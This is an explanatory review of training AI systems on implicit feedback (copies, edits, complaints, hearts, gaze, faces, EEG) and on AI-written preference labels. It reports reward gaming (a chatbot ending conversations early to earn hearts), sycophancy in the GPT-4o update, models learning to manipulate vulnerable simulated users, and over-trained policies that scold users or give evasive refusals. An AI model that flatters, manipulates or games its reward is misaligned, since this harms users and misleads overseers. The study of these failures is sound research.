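If the company counts silence as dislike, it gets both approval rates wrong and ranks them in the wrong order. The standard correction is inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is the chance that a user who likes an answer acts on it. Dividing the number of copies by the propensity gives the true number of likes.

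The same bias can affect the comparison between two answers to one prompt, which matters most for a reward model. Code is easier to copy than a prose explanation, so a model trained on raw copying data would favour code even if users liked both equally.

Weighting makes the estimates noisier, because when one copy stands for 20 likes, a few chance copies change the estimate a lot. In this example, the standard error of the approval rate is about 3 percentage points for factual answers and 12 for conversational ones.

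A more basic difficulty is that the company does not know the propensities. The 300 copies of factual answers could mean that users liked 600 and copied half, or liked 300 and copied them all.

### Estimating who would have responded

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to estimate liking and propensity together. Their method, ImplicitRM, adds two small networks to a frozen language model. One estimates p, the probability that the user likes an answer, and the other estimates t, the probability that the user is inclined to act. A copy requires both, so it has probability pt. If the user copied the answer, the method treats it as liked. If not, the probability that they liked it anyway is

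p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

With the correct values from the table, the probability that the user liked an uncopied answer is 43% if it is factual and 79% if it is conversational. Training then uses these probabilities as fractional labels, so the conversational answer counts as 79% liked and 21% disliked. For factual answers, the 300 copies plus 43% of the other 700 add up to 600 likes, as they should. The method recalculates the fractions as both networks improve.

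Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that this training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are right. But the recorded copies alone are not enough to ensure that they are. If the networks estimated p = 0.3 and t = 1 for factual answers, the formula would label every uncopied answer as disliked, and the estimate would stay at 30%. Any pair of values whose product is 0.3, including the true pair, fits the recorded copies equally well. A company could identify the true pair by asking a random sample of users directly, but that means collecting some explicit labels.

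Several of the researchers work at Xiaohongshu, a large Chinese social media company, but they tested ImplicitRM on simulated feedback. They took three datasets with ratings, converted each rating to liked or disliked, and hid some of the likes at random. The table shows how much of the variance in the original labels each method explained on test data.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
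|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Simple propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best other method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Simple weighting did so badly partly because the version in this test still counted silence as dislike. ImplicitRM needed both of its corrections. On PKU-SafeRLHF, its score fell to 0.68 when it ignored silent likes and to 0.65 when it stopped adjusting the propensities. On a safety benchmark judged by an AI model, a policy trained with ImplicitRM's rewards scored 0.93, against 0.84 for one trained with rewards that counted silence as dislike.

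The simulation is easier than real life in two ways. Simulated users never copy an answer they dislike, whereas a real user may copy faulty code to find out what is wrong with it. Simulated users also respond more often. In tests that varied the response rate, they acted on between 10% and 90% of the answers they liked, while Meta's users give hearts to about one message in a thousand.

### Edits

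A user who rewrites a draft email shows both what was wrong with it and what they wanted. The simplest way to use an edit is to label the final version as preferred to the draft. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) instead uses edits to learn one person's preferences without changing the model. Its method, CIPHER, shows a language model the draft and the edited version and asks it to describe a preference that would explain the changes, such as a preference for bullet points or an informal tone. When the user next needs help with a similar document, CIPHER retrieves the relevant descriptions and adds them to the prompt.

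Gao and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the user and measured success by edit distance, the number of tokens the user has to insert, delete or replace. Across 200 documents, CIPHER cut the total from 48,269 to 32,974 for summaries and from 31,103 to 8,391 for emails. A version given the simulated user's true preferences reduced the totals to 6,573 for summaries and 1,851 for emails.

There is much less evidence from people. In 11 of 15 comparisons, most of the seven evaluators preferred CIPHER's summary to the best rival method's. Three people also edited summaries, but they followed preferences the researchers had assigned them.

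A lack of edits is as ambiguous as a lack of copying. CIPHER treats a nearly unedited draft as confirmation that it inferred the user's preference correctly, but a real user might leave a draft alone because they have given up on it. Edit distance is also a crude measure of dissatisfaction, since deleting a single "not" can matter more than reformatting a whole page.

### Complaints and corrections

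Users complain in their next message more often than they leave ratings, and their complaints often explain what went wrong. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search 148,715 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, such as thanks, praise or requests for a revision. About 9% of the conversations contained dissatisfaction and 4% satisfaction. GPT-4's labels matched human experts' labels fairly well for satisfaction (kappa 0.69) and less well for dissatisfaction (0.50).

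To make a preference pair, Shi and colleagues label the answer that provoked the complaint as rejected. GPT-4 then summarises what the user wanted and writes a new answer, which is labelled as chosen. After training on these pairs, the win rate of the small model Phi 3 on the benchmark Arena-Hard rose from 15.4% to 32.4%. But a control model reached 30.5% after training on GPT-4's answers to ordinary prompts, with GPT-4 picking the winners. So almost 90% of the gain was possible without user feedback, presumably because both models learned to imitate GPT-4. The control did better on some other benchmarks.

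DRIFT does not use the stronger model. It first trains the policy on 491 pairs from conversations in which a user complained about one answer and was satisfied with the next. It then builds new pairs from real answers that drew complaints. The original answer is the rejected one, and the policy writes the chosen one, given the complaint and an instruction to improve. The policy trains on these pairs with DPO, then writes new chosen answers for the next round.

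On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, DRIFT raised the win rate of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters from 37.7% to 46.6%. After a correction for answer length, the win rate rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%. The 491 starting pairs had already brought it to 42.1%, so the thousands of further complaints added only 0.6 points. DRIFT did better on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult real requests, where the score rose from 48.7 to 51.7 and the starting pairs accounted for less than half a point of the gain.

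Nobody checks that DRIFT's chosen answers are better than the rejected ones. The rejected answers come from ChatGPT and the chosen ones from Qwen, so the policy may partly be learning to avoid ChatGPT's style. Pairing Qwen's answers with ChatGPT answers that users didn't complain about would show how much the complaints matter.

### How much a complaint can teach a model

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, ran a control of this kind, but used imitation instead of preference pairs. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to random prompts and to prompts whose original answers had drawn complaints, sometimes showing it the complaint. They then trained two older models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new answers. The table shows the results for WildChat prompts.

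| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Promote praised answers, discourage criticised ones | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers, random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers, prompts with complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

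Showing GPT-4o-mini the user's complaint helped on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but hurt badly on WildBench. One explanation Liu and colleagues suggest is that WildBench requests are already clear. A complaint often adds something the user had not mentioned, so a model trained on the improved answer learns to guess at unstated wishes instead of following the instructions.

Complaints are also hard to detect. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback messages that people had marked by hand, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. The definition of feedback is also unsettled. Liu and colleagues count a reworded request as negative feedback, and in their hand-labelled sample of 34 WildChat conversations, 30 of the users' second messages contained feedback. Shi and colleagues found signals in only about 13% of WildChat conversations.

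Liu and colleagues found that some users praise a chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused, so a policy that learns to earn more of this praise becomes less safe. Prompts that led to praise were also slightly more toxic than average.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that complaints are useful but AI judges fail to recognise this. They asked models to improve answers from real conversations with and without the user's feedback. With it, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases, up from 70% without it, and the much smaller Qwen3 8B did so in 53%, up from 26%. But when only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, a stronger Gemini model preferred that version 34% of the time for Gemini's answers and 54% for Qwen's.

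The results on real conversations are weak evidence, because an AI judge decided whether each answer had addressed the complaint, and only one of the two versions was written with access to it. When humans checked the judge's decisions, agreement was low (kappa 0.24). The evidence is stronger for answers in which the researchers had inserted a known error, such as a reversed condition in code. Agreement was higher there (kappa 0.81), and feedback raised the share of errors Gemini fixed from 86% to 96%. When only the version with feedback had fixed the error, the judge still preferred it just 55% of the time.

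This casts some doubt on the WildBench scores in the table, which came from GPT-4. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models, so they have not shown that complaints make better training data. They also found that only 48% of the complaints would apply to everyone who asked the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has revealed a personal need that other users may not share.

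### Training on hearts

Han and colleagues built a reward model from a million answers by Meta's chatbot, each labelled 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. They included extra answers with hearts to bring their share of the data to 10%. Across ten new versions of the chatbot, none of which had been trained on the reward model's score, the average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests.

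They then trained a policy on a weighted mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, and released three versions to users. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts in live test | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to 19%. The true interval is probably wider, because this one treats every prompt as independent although one person may send many.

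The goodbyes result directly from counting silence as 0. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model therefore learned when people give hearts as well as what they like, and the policy gained reward by ending conversations early. The version with the highest weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. Propensity weighting might have reduced the problem by giving less weight to hearts on farewells.

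Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention, which here means that a new user is still active in the second week. When the share of a user's first-day answers with hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. But the live test raised that share by less than 0.03 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, a change that small would raise the odds by about 0.02%.

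Retention measures engagement, which is how much people use a product, and they may keep using it for reasons other than satisfaction. The increase in hearts was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users may return out of attachment. Someone who gets a complete answer to a factual question may have no reason to come back that day.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the new version as "overly flattering or agreeable". In a longer account soon afterwards, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

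Ratings were probably only one cause of the flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they might have contributed to the problem. OpenAI did not publish a test that separated their effects. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

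In response, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This addresses the right problem, since flattery may please people at first but serve them badly later. But Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from a single answer.

### Whether safeguards contain the problem

Companies can average over many users, filter out bad feedback, and combine user ratings with separate measures of quality. Averaging removes random error, such as accidental taps, but the link between goodbyes and hearts was not random, so more data would only have made it clearer. Good average results from a live test with users also misled OpenAI. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, they persuaded the company to release the update, although some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off.

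Harm to a small group can also go unnoticed in an average. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models on approval from simulated users, some of whom would reward manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. If manipulation raised approval among that 2% from 50% to 100%, overall approval would rise by one percentage point, and the new model would look like an improvement. Someone who read 50 random conversations, each with a different user, would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

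Filtering works best when the problem is visible in a single conversation. An AI filter can recognise that the request for a vegan recipe is personal, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' filtering decisions. But a heart on a friendly goodbye looks harmless, because the problem appears only across many conversations. Meta's reward model also gave low scores to justified refusals, and filtering its training data with a safety classifier barely helped. Williams and Carroll found that filtering with an AI judge reduced manipulation in some settings and backfired in others.

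Separate quality measures have the best evidence. With a low weight on hearts, Meta's policy lost little helpfulness and did not repeat its goodbyes, although it still used "bye" almost three times as often as before. This protection depends on the balance between rewards, which OpenAI's update upset, and on measuring the right failure. OpenAI's tests before release missed the flattery, and OpenAI had not explicitly told its testers to look for it. Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule that would reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. This would stop a policy from giving up helpfulness to gain hearts, but it would not stop flattery that the helpfulness model also scores highly.

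## Gaze, facial expressions and brain signals as feedback for robots and game-playing agents

Researchers were training robots and game-playing programs on implicit feedback before chatbots became common. In this work, the policy is an agent that acts step by step, and a person either demonstrates the task or watches the agent attempt it. A demonstrator's gaze can show which objects matter. An observer's facial expressions or brain activity can show whether an action looked like a mistake, so these signals are closer to preference labels than gaze is.

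### Which reward explains a demonstration

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain a set of demonstrations, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given a reward and finds a policy that earns a lot of it. A robot can then use the inferred reward to decide what to do in new situations. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that demonstrations alone cannot identify the reward, because several rewards may lead to the same best behaviour.

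In *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning*, Saran, Thomaz and colleagues (2019) put a bowl and a plate side by side with a gap between them, and asked people to place a ladle either to the right of the bowl or to the left of the plate. Both instructions lead to the same spot, so the movement doesn't show which one the person was following. This matters if someone moves the bowl, because the two instructions then lead to different spots.

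The participants wore eye-tracking glasses, and on average they looked longer at the object named in their instruction. Saran and colleagues used this to adjust the probability of each candidate reward R, given the demonstrations D and the gaze G:

P(R | D, G) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R | G)

The first factor is how likely someone with reward R would be to act as the demonstrator did, and it cannot distinguish between the two interpretations of the ladle demonstration. The second factor favours rewards that give more weight to the objects people looked at longer. Suppose someone looks at the bowl for three seconds and the plate for one. A reward based on the plate gets a penalty of 3, the ratio of the two times, and a reward based on the bowl gets none. The published formula gives negative numbers, so it is presumably the logarithm of a probability. If so, the gaze data make the reward based on the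 bowl e³, or about 20, times as likely as the one based on the plate.

The researchers then tested the learned rewards on 100 simulated arrangements of the bowl and plate. The table shows how much reward the robot lost by choosing the wrong place, averaged over the two instructions.

| Video demonstrations | Loss without gaze | Loss with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Five | 0.36 | 0.03 |

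Here recorded gaze supplied information that the rest of the data lacked. Without gaze, four extra demonstrations did not help, because they all ended at the same ambiguous spot. Predicted gaze could not have helped much either, since the scene looked the same under both instructions.

It is only a proof of concept with one task. The participants had just heard the name of the object, which may have drawn their eyes to it. Another demonstration with the bowl and plate farther apart would also have settled the question, and these demonstrations took 25 seconds at most. Gaze could save more time when people teach by moving the robot's arm, which took them two to seven minutes. But when they taught this way, they kept glancing at the robot's gripper, and gaze reduced the loss by less.

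### Teaching an agent where to look

Most later work uses gaze to teach a neural network which parts of an image matter. For *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019), four amateur players spent 117 hours on 20 Atari video games while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The researchers made the game pause at every frame until the player pressed a key, because people take 250 to 300 milliseconds to react. At the usual speed of 60 frames a second, the recording would have paired each key press with an image about 17 frames after the one that prompted it.

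Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, used these data to add an extra loss to three training methods:

gaze loss = Σ g × log(g / f)

The loss compares g, each screen region's share of the player's gaze, with f, its share of the network's activity. If the player looks only at the ball, the loss is 2.3 when the network gives the ball 10% of its activity and 0.69 when it gives it 50%. Saran, Zhang and colleagues present the loss as a penalty only for neglecting what the player looked at. However, the network's shares must add up to one, so activity elsewhere also raises the loss.

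One of the three methods, T-REX, is a form of inverse reinforcement learning that closely resembles chatbot reward modelling. It applies the Bradley–Terry formula to pairs of game recordings, using game scores to decide which is better. Adding the gaze loss improved the final policy's score by 390% on average, but the standard error was 204 percentage points, so a few games with huge gains dominate the average. More informatively, scores rose in 15 of the 20 games, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. With behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the player's actions, 15 minutes of data gave better results with the gaze loss than without it in 19 games.

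A model trained on the players' eye movements predicted the gaze maps. Saran, Zhang and colleagues ran some of the controls that are missing from studies of predicted gaze in chatbot reward models. Maps of movement on the screen helped less than gaze maps. They also tested an older method that feeds gaze to a second branch of the network. When they gave that branch an ordinary copy of the game image instead of gaze, the policy still beat plain behavioural cloning, so some of the older method's benefit came from its extra capacity.

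### Robots and vision-language models in 2026

Robotics researchers now apply similar losses to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, used predicted gaze to guide such a model's attention. Average success on a set of simulated tasks rose from 82.0% to 90.8%, and on three tasks with a real robot it rose by 8 to 12 percentage points. The gain depended on giving gaze very little weight. Multiplying that weight by ten almost eliminated the gain, and multiplying it by 10,000 reduced success to 41.6%.

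Their main experiments do not show whether the attention maps had to resemble human gaze. *GazeAct* (2026) provides better evidence, using gaze recorded from people operating a robot remotely. Training on the operators' gaze gave the highest success rate on every task, beating maps that favoured the centre of the image, treated all regions equally, or came from a model that predicts which regions are eye-catching.

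Another approach has the robot predict, before it moves, where a person would look. In *GazeVLA*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on more than 150 million frames of first-person video with hand and gaze recordings. The robot demonstrations needed no gaze data. On six real tasks, the model's success rate was 12.1 percentage points higher than that of π0.5, a leading robot model. It also beat a version trained on the same data without gaze prediction, so the extra video does not explain the whole gain.

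Gaze has improved the accuracy of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, by less. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) recorded 7,109 trials in which people read charts, counted objects or searched pictures. A large AI model turned the recordings into written reasoning, with each step tied to a place in the image. A smaller model learned to imitate this reasoning and was then trained with reinforcement learning, which mainly rewarded correct answers and did not reward matching human gaze.

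| How the written reasoning used gaze | Accuracy after imitation | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Final match with human gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 64.2% | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| A step for every fixation | 55.9% | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| A step for every fixation, taken from other examples | 55.8% | not reported | not reported |
| As a loose guide | 65.3% | 68.8% | 1.15 |

The last column is in bits per fixation, and people's gaze matches other people's at 1.97. A model that had to explain every fixation was no more accurate than one given fixations from the wrong examples, probably because people often look back at things to refresh their memory, which a model doesn't need to do. Gaze worked better as a loose guide, but its small advantage in accuracy disappeared after reinforcement learning, although where the model looked was still more human-like.

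Developers may also be able to get attention maps without recording anyone. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) takes them from a vision-language model and needs no extra human annotation.

### Reading approval from faces

For *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi. The taxi earned $6 for each passenger, lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and lost $5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care how it did. They knew that the researchers were recording their reactions, but not that an agent would learn from those reactions.

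Software measured facial muscle and head movements in the video. A neural network then estimated which of the three rewards had just occurred. The correct answers for training came from the game, so nobody had to label preferences.

The network had to rank the passenger, roadblock and parked car by value from a person's reactions alone. It did significantly better than guessing on episodes it had not seen. The task is hard for people too. When the six researchers tried it on similar recordings, they put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best of them got 78% right.

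A single reaction is therefore too unreliable to use directly as a reward. Instead, the agent kept a probability for each possible ranking of the three objects, updated it after every event, and followed the policy that suited the most probable ranking. In ten live sessions, each with a new person, it beat a random policy in nine, though a random policy is easy to beat. In seven sessions, it settled on a ranking that led to the best behaviour.

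Cui and colleagues also adapted the network to judge eight recorded movements of a robot arm sorting rubbish. Its scores, averaged over viewers, had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the true rewards. This shows some transfer to a new task but doesn't test transfer to new people, because the same viewers had supplied the training data.

People smiled often, but about equally at good and bad events, so earlier systems that treated a smile as approval probably made many mistakes. People also reacted in much the same way to losing $1 and losing $5, so faces may show whether an event was good or bad more reliably than how much it mattered.

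### Reading mistakes from brain activity

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When people notice a mistake, including one made by a machine, the signal shows a characteristic dip called an error-related potential. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) recorded these potentials while people watched an agent play three simple games at a rate of one move every 1.5 seconds.

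The decoder takes 0.8 seconds of EEG for each move, filters out noise, and compares the signal with typical responses to right and wrong moves. Given one right and one wrong move, it would tell them apart 89% of the time in a maze game, 83% in a catching game and 77% in a game of moving a cursor to a target. A decoder trained on the catching game still reached 81% in the maze. Transfer between games matters because training a decoder requires moves already known to be right or wrong, and in a new task nobody may know which are which.

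The simplest way to turn the decoder's output into a reward is to subtract a penalty whenever it detects an error. But someone has to watch the whole training run, which took about 2,070 moves in the maze. Xu and colleagues instead had people watch 20 example games beforehand and trained a reward model on the decoded reactions. This took about 506 moves, or 13 minutes of watching. Agents learned up to 2.25 times as fast when they received this reward in addition to the game's own.

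False alarms are a serious problem for such a decoder. In a more detailed analysis of the maze, it correctly classified 73% of wrong moves and 70% of right ones. If 20 moves in 100 are wrong, it catches about 15 of them but also flags 24 of the 80 right moves, so most of its alarms are false. When the agent improves to five wrong moves in 100, almost nine in ten alarms are false. It therefore made sense for Xu and colleagues to give the brain-based reward less weight as training went on, which made learning more stable.

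They also argue that EEG is more accurate than asking people. Crowd workers who judged moves by key press at the same speed correctly identified 74% of right moves and 53% of wrong ones. But those workers took part online and had only 1.5 seconds to respond, while the EEG participants were in a supervised experiment. A fairer test would pause the game for the key press, as Atari-HEAD did.

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, moved to a harder task, a simulated robot arm with seven joints and obstacles in its way. If p is the decoder's probability that a person saw an error, the agent's reward is

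r = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

With α at 0.3, the success rate rose from 22% to 37%. At 0.5 it fell to 14% because the arm became too cautious. The results varied widely, with standard deviations of around 40 percentage points. The EEG came from an existing dataset of people watching other robot actions, so it recorded no reactions to this arm. Kim and colleagues do not explain how they matched old reactions to new movements, so the study is weak evidence that live brain signals would help.

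### Calibration, timing and attention

Most of these systems need some adjustment for each person. The Atari-HEAD players recalibrated the eye tracker before every 15-minute session. In the ladle study, the tracker never worked well for two of the 20 participants. EEG accuracy ranged from 58% for one of Xu and colleagues' participants to 83% for another. Kim and colleagues trained each decoder on other people's recordings, which would avoid individual calibration if it works with live feedback.

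An agent also has to work out which event caused a reaction. Brain responses are fast enough that they can be matched to individual moves 1.5 seconds apart. Facial reactions are slower and less regular. In the taxi study, frowns and nods typically began about 1.5 seconds after an event, but reactions could start almost three seconds before an event if people saw it coming. If the taxi passes a roadblock and then picks up a passenger, a frown might be a reaction to either event.

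The watcher may also be reacting to something other than the agent. Cui and colleagues' participants sat in an isolated room with nothing to do but watch, whereas someone at home might frown at their phone while a robot cleans the floor. The agent would then need to detect what the person was looking at, possibly with an eye tracker.

Facial expressions are the cheapest signal to record because they need only a camera. EEG needs a cap of electrodes, and accurate gaze recording usually needs special glasses or a desktop tracker. These equipment costs are easier to justify for gaze than for the other signals, because developers can record gaze once and train a robot that needs no tracker afterwards. A person whose face or brain signals provide the reward has to watch new behaviour unless a reward model is trained to replace them, as in Xu and colleagues' second method.

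## How a language model is used to label preferences

An AI labeller is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses and returns a preference label. It can judge responses that nobody has seen, whereas gaze, clicks and brain signals require a person to read or watch the policy's output. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) means training a policy on such labels. People still influence the labels through the instructions they write, the examples they choose and the human data used to train the labeller.

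### From a prompt to a soft label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a study by Google researchers, shows the basic procedure. The labeller's prompt begins with an instruction, for example to output 1 or 2 depending on which of two summaries is better. One or more solved examples may follow. The original text and the two summaries come next, and the prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=" so that the natural next token is a number.

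A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The researchers take the probabilities of "1" and "2", which stand for the first and second responses, and divide each by their sum. If "1" has a probability of 0.56 and "2" has 0.24, the first response gets 0.56/0.80, or 0.70. This is a soft label, which records which response is preferred and how strongly.

The order of the responses can affect the label, so the researchers query the language model twice, swapping the responses the second time, and average the two labels. For example, if response A gets 0.70 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, its final label is 0.55.

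| Order | Label for A | Label for B | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.70 | 0.30 | A |
| B first | 0.40 | 0.60 | B |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.45 | A, narrowly |

A single query would have favoured whichever response came first, with no sign of a problem. Querying the labeller with both orders reveals this effect, and averaging the two results shows that the labeller barely distinguishes between the responses. In the study, the largest labeller chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%.

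A reward model can train on soft labels directly. If p is the label for A, the loss for the pair is

−p log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) log σ(r(B) − r(A))

The loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the label. For a label of 0.55, this gap is 0.20 points. Labels from the single queries would have pushed the reward model towards a gap of 0.85 points in A's favour or 0.41 in B's.

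Researchers can also ask the labeller to explain which response is better, then add the explanation to the prompt and ask for the number. This raised agreement with human labels by at most 1.4 percentage points. Solved examples in the prompt helped only with judging harmlessness, and eight of them lowered agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%. Averaging the results from 16 different explanations also made the labels worse. The choice of labeller mattered much more than the prompt, and agreement differed by 15 points between the largest and smallest labellers.

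AI feedback still requires human work. The longer instructions resemble the usual guidelines for human annotators, and the researchers picked the examples by hand. They also chose the best prompt for each task by comparing the labels from each candidate with 3,000 to 4,000 human labels. A few hundred would not have been enough to separate prompts whose agreement with the human labels differed by only a point or two. Google had already trained the labeller, a version of PaLM 2, on examples of following instructions, though not with reinforcement learning.

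### Written principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced AI preference labels a year earlier in *Constitutional AI*. To train a harmless chatbot without human labels for harmfulness, they wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution. Under one principle, the labeller should choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

The first stage of the method uses no preference labels. A chatbot trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful content. It then criticises and rewrites its answer four times, each time following a randomly chosen principle. The researchers train a new model to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second stage, that model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a labeller picks one according to a randomly chosen principle. The labeller's probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)"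 give a soft label, much as in the Google study.

AI labels replaced human labels only for harmlessness. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The chatbot in the first stage had also learned from human helpfulness labels. People wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a model generated the rest.

Soft labels worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1, but they lost almost all of this advantage when the labeller wrote out its reasoning first. Once the labeller has written that answer A is better, it gives "(A)" a probability close to 1. No finite score gap fits a label of exactly 1, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Policies trained on such labels gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues therefore limited every label to between 0.4 and 0.6, which worked better than limits of 0.2 and 0.8.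 The score gap that best fits a label of 0.6 is 0.41 points. Most labels end up at one of the limits, so they show which answer the labeller preferred but not how confident it was.

Crowd workers found the resulting policies less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than policies trained on human labels for both qualities. However, the human labels came from an earlier project in which annotators had often rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". The crowd workers who compared the finished policies had instructions to prefer replies that explained the objection. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the change in instructions. AI labels do make such changes easier, because when the goal changes, a developer can rewrite a principle and relabel the data automatically, while human labels have to be collected again.

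Too much training produced policies that scolded users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

Anthropic's *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) tested a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". Writing one sentence takes almost no human effort, but this one is so vague that the labelling model's interpretation of it depends on what the model learned from human writing and earlier training.

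### Scores instead of comparisons

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 score responses instead of choosing between them. They collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 received all four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, giving a reason for every score. The researchers then averaged each answer's four scores and used the averages to form preference pairs. For example, if A scores 5, 2, 4 and 4 while B scores 4, 5, 4 and 4, B is preferred by 4.25 to 3.75, and the separate scores show that this is because B was more truthful.

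People had to write a description of what each score means, and many prompts came from real users. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on human feedback, so the model's judgments indirectly reflect the preferences of OpenAI's annotators.

A reward model trained only on these scores had an average preference accuracy of 66.8% on four human-labelled datasets. Adding human labels raised the average to 71.0%, but almost all of the gain came from three datasets whose training labels had been added. On the fourth, WebGPT, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%. The reward model seems to have learned from the human labels what particular groups of annotators preferred, without getting better at judging unfamiliar data.

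Scoring two responses separately can give a different label from comparing them directly. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), the two methods disagreed 60% of the time, for both people and AI labellers. Choosing between the responses at random would produce disagreement only half the time, so this figure presumably includes many pairs with tied ratings. Ties are also a practical problem, because a reward model can't learn from a tied pair which response is better.

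Scores can also replace the reward model. In the direct version of RLAIF that the Google researchers tested, the labeller scores each answer from 1 to 10 while the policy is training. The reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the labeller assigns to each, then rescaled to between −1 and 1. For example, if 6, 7 and 8 have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 7.1 before rescaling.

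Reward models learn from the starting policy's answers and often become less reliable as the policy changes. Direct scoring avoids this problem, but the labeller must run on every answer produced in training, so the researchers used a small labeller to reduce computation. The only new human input is a sentence or two describing a good answer.

For some tasks, people can provide a more objective kind of input, an answer key. In *HRLAIF*, the labeller checks the final answers to maths and multiple-choice questions against the key. It always prefers a correct response to a wrong one, and compares the reasoning only when both are correct. Most public datasets of such questions already include the answers, but people may have to write them for private datasets.

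### AI and human labels compared

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compared AI labels with human labels for the same task under the same conditions, which Constitutional AI had not done. It trained two policies from the same small PaLM 2 model, one against a reward model built on human labels and the other against a reward model built on labels from a much larger PaLM 2. Human evaluators then ranked the answers. The table shows how often, in percent, they preferred the first policy in each row.

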